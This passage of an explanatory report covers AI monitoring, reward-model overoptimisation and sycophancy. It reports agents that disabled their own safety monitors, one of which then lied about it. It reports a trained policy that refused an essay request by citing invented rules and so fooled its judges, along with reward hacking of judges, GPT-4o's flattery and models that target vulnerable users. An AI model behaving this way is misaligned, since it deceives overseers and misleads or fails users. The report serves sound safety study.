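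OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those on two related models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI says this is partly because it tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. According to Diario TI, the post gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell what share of cases each monitor missed.

### Activity that never reaches a monitor

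Random review covers only the activity that the monitoring system receives. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system when it switched off alerts meant for the security team. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it applied them to the alerts too. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

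OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It doesn't yet know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Outside reviewers found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version of the system, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

The agents' reasons make no difference to the estimate of misses. If an agent runs without a monitor, its actions aren't among the million unflagged items in the example, so neither the estimate of 60 nor the upper limit of 175 includes them. Raising the sampling rate from 5% to 100% wouldn't capture them either. The developer needs a separate record of which agents are running, perhaps from the systems that allocate computing time, to compare with the list of agents being monitored.

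## Reward models and AI judges used as training targets

OpenAI keeps its misalignment flags out of the reward, but developers also train models on the scores of reward models and AI judges, which risks overoptimisation. Measuring overoptimisation is expensive because someone has to keep judging the true quality of the answers throughout training, and detecting small differences between two stages of training takes a great many human ratings.

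### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a large reward model, the "gold model", whose score they treated as the true quality of an answer. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy's answers for a proxy's score and graded the same answers with the gold model, whose grades did not affect the optimisation.

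This copies ordinary reward-model training, except that the true score can now be measured easily enough to chart. It leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want, which matters when the raters are a product's own users.

The experiment's results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show that the proxy and gold scores can move in opposite directions. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Out of 30,000, its top answer was one about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Results for a single question are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

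### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To draw that curve, Gao and colleagues needed a scale for the amount of optimisation. They used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

KL = sum over possible answers of new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

The logarithm is natural. If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL is 0. If the new policy always gives an answer that the original gave one time in 1,000, the KL is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

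The simplest way to optimise for a proxy is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt. The policy's weights stay the same, but the kept answers have a different distribution from ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues calculate the KL between the two as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a KL of 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Each further unit of KL requires nearly three times as many answers, so best-of-n is a slow way to move far from the original policy.

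Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step and has no similar constraint. In the experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

### The fitted laws

Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

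reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The original policy scores 0. The coefficient α sets how quickly true quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake the gains. Both depend on the proxy. The table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
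| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, which is 2 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. A developer using best-of-n with this proxy would waste a lot of computation long before losing the whole gain. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance (7.4 times the KL), but training can get that far simply by continuing.

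Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves, as in the earlier example of picking the best of several replies, average quality always rises with the proxy score. A fall requires errors that grow as answers become less like the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind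 account for most of β, though they didn't test this directly.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In the worked example, halving β to 0.125 would double the peak gold score and move the peak to d = 4, which best-of-n would reach only with 24 million answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and only β changed.

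More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, since it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the proxy's errors sooner. This is only somewhat reassuring, because it rests on two sizes of a 2020 model family.

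Many developers try to prevent overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would. The penalty also raised the proxy score at any given distance from the original without raising the gold score, so the proxy became more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

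KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning increased it much more than best-of-n did for the same gain in proxy score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A limit of KL = 4 that suits best-of-n could therefore stop reinforcement learning long before its peak.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Quality, measured by GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of Reddit posts, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the rise and fall is better established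 than the exact equation.

### What M comparisons can support

A developer can find α and β only by measuring true quality at several distances, and someone who could do that cheaply wouldn't need a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, therefore asked how much improvement is possible given M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers suitable. They prove that the average gain of any policy is at most

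σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. K imposes a similar limit because a policy that has moved by K can do about as well as one that picks the best of e^K answers.

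Suppose that p is 1% and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. Allowing a KL of more than 7.6 doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 14%, and doubling the limit would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when M and K are very large, but the gap can be much wider at ordinary sizes. With the numbers above, their construction compares every pair among 447 answers, only four or five of which would suit any one prompt.

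They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimisation. The risk is plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it, since it bounds the gain and not the point at which quality starts to fall. The proxy in their construction scores each answer at its average true quality given the data, so the expected proxy score equals the expected true quality, and further optimisation never lowers either. Declines happen with real proxies because they fall short of that ideal.

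Nobody knows p in practice, and the theorem also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality, that the starting policy has no information about quality, and, most importantly, that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Reward models are useful because similar answers tend to be similarly good, so real comparisons may support a larger gain than the theorem allows.

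Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n achieved with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. For the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √(log M) fit slightly but significantly better. The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but because the researchers added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, it can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also located each peak using the gold model, which a developer training on human preferences doesn't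 have.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Larger proxies hold up better as training targets, so a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring might also do better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the gold-model design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3 models as judges. Judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and judges with reasoning had 1.7 to 8 billion. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores.

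Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chatbots with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reference graded the chatbots on 1,000 separate prompts.

The policies eventually earned nearly the maximum score from almost every judge. With judges that didn't reason, the reference's scores rose and then fell sharply, as in the 2022 experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest of these judges, and the reference's scores fell each time.

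With the main 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which looks like success on a chart. Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a policy based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbid writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

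In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rules as real, found nothing adversarial and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The grading instructions already said to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor quality. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success. They read more than 100 of the policy's answers, all of which used the same strategy. The high reference scores therefore came from answers that misled both the reference and the judge, and the users in these examples got no help.

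The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3 on both. Its answers included made-up extra requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as part of the user's request and use to mark down the other answer.

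Imitating the reference's reasoning seems to have been essential. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges to match only the reference's scores, not its reasoning, the policies fooled the judges but not the reference. Policies trained against an untuned Qwen3 reasoning judge made only small gains in the reference's score. The likely explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the reference also learns to make the same mistakes, so outputs that fool the judge fool the reference too. If so, training a judge to match its reference more closely can make overoptimisation harder to detect, because the reference's score no longer falls.

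Gao and colleagues had warned that their laws might stop holding once policies could manipulate the model that scored them. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. In this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned by trial and error to manipulate a judge half its size.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't predict how well it will work as a reward. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and also handles numerical scores.

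| Judge, fine-tuned on the reference's scores | Agreement with reference | Reference's score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, given marking criteria written by the reference | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Low |
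| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to low reference scores, and a judge almost four points below it led to high ones. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point, yet had opposite results. A developer choosing by agreement would have learned nothing useful about either outcome. (The high scores weren't a sign of good answers, of course, so none of the six was a safe choice.)

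Other researchers have found the same mismatch. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges did about equally well on three standard benchmarks, and reward rose steadily during training with each. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, technical, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B, a larger judge, collapsed. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies directly on preferences and found that, after accounting for model size, those that ranked pairs of answers more accurately didn't write better answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three more studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger language models.

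*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores predicted performance in best-of-n selection well, but that a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. This makes sense because best-of-n selects from the original policy's answers, which are usually closer to those in a test set than the answers of a policy that has been trained further.

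A test set counts each mistake as often as it happens to occur there, but training can make a rare mistake common. Whether it does so depends on the policy as well as the judge, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns and calculated what they call the exposure of each before training:

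exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Each step produced 256 answers. If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy gets about 6 undeserved rewards per step. If the policy writes a pattern in only 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the policy gets about 0.7. The judge is worse at rejecting the second pattern, but the policy is likely to learn the first one sooner.

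On its own, the policy almost never wrote these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In six more runs, the researchers added just two patterns and recorded their predictions in advance. The policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure every time, even though that pattern was the less frequent of the two in two runs and the less often accepted in the other four.

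One judge had an overall accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from, but the policy exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. The judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Almost no ordinary answer looks like that, so the flaw barely affected the judge's measured accuracy.

Problem difficulty mattered too, since all the exploitation happened on hard problems, even when the judge had the same flaws on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues also used GRPO, in which a reward counts for more when fewer answers in the group receive one. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5, but if the judge accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On hard problems the policy seldom gets a reward for a correct answer, so an answer that exploits a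 flaw in the judge gets a large advantage.

Exposure describes only the start of training, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. The study also covers only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns already on the list, and nobody would have listed an invented ban on essays before Liu and colleagues' policy produced one. In the control runs, where the researchers added no patterns to the data, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, so a policy doesn't always exploit a flawed judge.

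### Retraining on fresh outputs

When a proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, the obvious response is to collect judgements of the policy's new answers and retrain the proxy on them. *RewardBench 2* similarly advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of downloading the finished model.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning law implies for repeated retraining. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round, the final gold score is

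d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.2. Four rounds of d = 1 give a total of 4.0, because each round stops before the proxy's errors become serious.

This is a calculation, and Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment. It assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together. It also implies that more rounds always help, without limit, so, as they acknowledge, it must fail when the rounds become very short.

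Retraining can also turn into a series of narrow repairs. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had first exploited, the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. A retrained judge might work better than a rule against one string, because it might learn to reject the whole family of tricks.

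The fresh labels have to come from a source that doesn't misjudge the new answers. If Liu and colleagues had used gpt-oss-120b to label their policy's refusals and retrained the judge on those labels, the new judge would have learned to give the refusals full marks. For answers like these, retraining needs human labels or a reference with different weaknesses.

### Combining several judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several judges and uses the average or the lowest score. With the lowest score, a bad answer must fool every judge to earn a high reward. Whether an ensemble helps depends on how often its judges make the same errors, as it did for the canary classifiers.

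Suppose the policy writes a worthless pattern 4% of the time and each of three judges accepts it 60% of the time. With one judge, the exposure is 6.1. If the judges' errors are independent, all three accept the pattern 22% of the time and the exposure falls to 2.2, still above 1.9, the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the exposure stays at 6.1 and the developer pays for two extra judges that add no protection.

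Different judges may make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues' policy misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, even though the two had different prompts and grading formats. Both models come from OpenAI, so judges from different developers might overlap less, but the experiment didn't test that. Liu and colleagues suggest ensembles and adversarial training (training the judge on attempts to fool it) as future work. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research on reward-model ensembles, which "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one of the cited papers, from 2023. On the available evidence, an ensemble is worth trying when its members differ substantially, but the policy's answers still need to be checked.

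### Stopping early

Stopping early is the remedy that needs the fewest resources, and the fitted laws suggest that the timing doesn't have to be precise. In the worked best-of-n example, the gold score is 0.94 or higher from d = 1.5 to d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 25 to 1,400 answers per prompt. Stopping somewhat too soon therefore lowers the gold score only slightly, and it saves computation.

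However, the peak can come very early. When Rafailov and colleagues let the policy move relatively far from the original, most of their runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the training data. A developer who first checked quality at the end of the pass would have missed the best version of the model.

A developer can't use the training score to decide when to stop training, because the score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked. The developer needs a separate measurement of the current answers, and a corrected judge score is suitable only if the human labels used to correct it come from those answers. With 200 human labels at each check, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to locate the peak exactly but narrow enough to detect a large drop in quality.

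A model can replace the human raters only while the policy hasn't learned to mislead it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a rule that stopped training when the reference model's score fell would never have triggered for the policy that refused to write essays. The score rose fastest after the policy had apparently discovered the trick. Reading the answers would have revealed the problem almost at once, since the trick appeared in all of the roughly 100 answers the researchers examined.

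## User ratings and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people, so they left out any difference between what raters choose and what is good for them. That difference mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies fuelled users' anger or urged them to act on impulse.

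OpenAI explained the episode in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The second gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier GPT-4o update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the new update, known internally as HH |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) |
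| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second statement |

### How ratings became a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give replies. According to OpenAI's first statement, the company already used such ratings in some way to shape its models, so the new element was presumably the separate reward.

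Neither statement explains how OpenAI turned past ratings into a reward for new replies, which no user has rated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with heart reactions. The company collected a million replies from its Meta AI chatbot, with the conversations that preceded them, and trained a reward model to predict whether the user had added a heart to each one.

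Ratings like these cost almost nothing to collect and come from people doing real tasks, but few people leave them. Users added a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, most often in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing. The reward model trained on these hearts gave higher scores to warm replies and farewells. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

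Ratings also come too early to reflect a user's long-term interests. Someone who receives undeserved praise for a business plan may click thumbs-up within seconds and lose money on the plan a year later, after the rating has entered the training data. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

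Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and how often people return is a doubtful substitute for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but the result is still a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit.

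### How far OpenAI established the cause

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

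Adding a new reward signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin.

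Changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. If the candid reply leads by 0.10 and each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.04, the candid reply stays ahead after any one change but falls 0.02 behind after all three.

To establish the cause, OpenAI could have retrained the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and compared how sycophantic the resulting models were. Neither statement describes such an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published the analysis.

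Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Those included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If OpenAI first added the ratings reward in April, that reward can't explain the March version's sycophancy.

Ordinary preference training may have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, since people tend to prefer replies that affirm the user and reward models tend to score those replies higher. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents evidence that models also change their answers to match sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models matched the outside source's answer more often than the user's. Seeking approval is therefore unlikely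 to be the whole cause of sycophancy. The ratings reward probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

### The checks before release

OpenAI did test the update. The table combines its own account with that of Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, on fixed test sets | Generally good |
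| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Comparison test with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage | Users preferred the update and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
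| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

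OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users than to its testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers who find something odd about every update would also flag the bad ones, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out well.

### Why the comparison test was not independent

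Using approval as a reward assumes that the reward predicts what users will approve of and that users approve of what is good for them. A comparison test that counts approval can check only the first assumption.

Suppose users approve of 70% of accurate replies and 40% of inaccurate ones, and flattery raises both rates by 15 percentage points. A version that is accurate 80% of the time and never flatters gets 64% approval. If an update lowers accuracy to 70% but flatters everyone, approval rises to 76%. The test would show a 12-point improvement, and adding more users would only make that figure more precise.

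The first assumption still needs checking, because a model can learn to give responses that earn a high predicted rating but that real users dislike. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's scores and the rate of heart reactions in live tests of ten chatbot versions, none trained directly to earn hearts. This is good evidence that the reward model could predict hearts for such versions, but it doesn't show whether the people who added hearts had received good advice.

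Liu and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, because when the trained judge overrated an answer, so did the reference it imitated. In OpenAI's case, the shared weakness was that people like flattery. The usage figures weren't a separate check either, because flattered users may also come back more often.

A comparison test can also miss harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average approval would reveal little about such a model. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a test on 10,000 typical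 users would include about seven of them.

An independent check has to measure something that flattery cannot improve. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses one such method, adapted from an existing benchmark. The method takes real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and presents each one to the model twice, once from each side. If the model tells both parties that they were in the right, it is siding with whoever is asking, and the test can detect this without relying on either party's approval.

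### What OpenAI changed, and whether sycophancy fell

In its second statement, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on expert impressions if necessary, even when comparison tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to publish known limitations with each update.

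The first published measurements came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large reductions, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The system card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, part of the measured improvement could come from the model shifting to forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect. Testing on real traffic makes the conversations more realistic, but the grader could still be the one used in training.

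In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, outside researchers Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used human graders to assess 20-turn conversations in which a language model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or similar ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

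Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models on a longer conversation. Each model received the same transcript of up to 116 turns, in which a researcher played a depressed, withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that reality was a simulation. As the transcript grew longer, the high-risk group, which included GPT-4o, tended to perform worse, while the low-risk group, which included GPT-5.2 Instant, intervened more strongly.

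The direction of the change is therefore fairly well supported, at least for conversations about delusions, but its size is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, which most researchers use, as it did in the chat interface. GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed between August and October. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, found that small details of the prompt template could change which of two models looked more sycophantic.

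None of these comparisons includes the withdrawn update. Nicholls and colleagues, for instance, tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so their results suggest that the model already had serious problems before OpenAI added the new reward. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Using ratings alongside other signals

Ratings may still be worth using. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines don't necessarily want what ordinary users want, and that ratings can supply the missing information. They trained three versions of a Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

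| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often add one when a conversation ends. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition at the lower weight and consider that version a healthy balance.

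This is reasonable evidence that a modest weight does much less damage than a large one, but its gain is also less certain. The 95% interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled even at the lower weight, and both versions became somewhat less safe. None of the three rewards was designed specifically to detect flattery, so the experiment doesn't show that a small weight would have prevented OpenAI's problem.

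Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. If a user's share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. But the 28% increase was only from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change that small would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

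Han and colleagues suggest a safer way to combine the signals, which they left for future work. A developer would count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. If the developer instead adds the rewards together, a large enough gain in approval can make up for a less helpful reply, as in the candid and flattering replies above. A minimum helpfulness score prevents this, provided the helpfulness model doesn't itself reward flattery.

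## Lie detectors in preference training

User ratings reward answers that people like at the time, and people may like a convincing lie as much as the truth. A developer with a lie detector could use it to decide which answers need a more careful rating. But because the detector would then influence training, the model might learn to tell only the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that this kind of training can make a model honest, but can also produce one that lies in almost every answer and evades the detector.

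### How the detector affects the labels

The procedure uses two groups of labellers. Careful labellers recognise and reject lies, but they are expensive. Lies mislead the cheaper labellers, so they tend to prefer a lie to the truth.

Careful labellers first mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains an activation probe on these. The probe then scores a much larger set. The careful labellers review the answers it flags, and cheaper labellers review the rest. Their choices produce pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The developer trains the model on these pairs, so the probe influences the model only through the labels.

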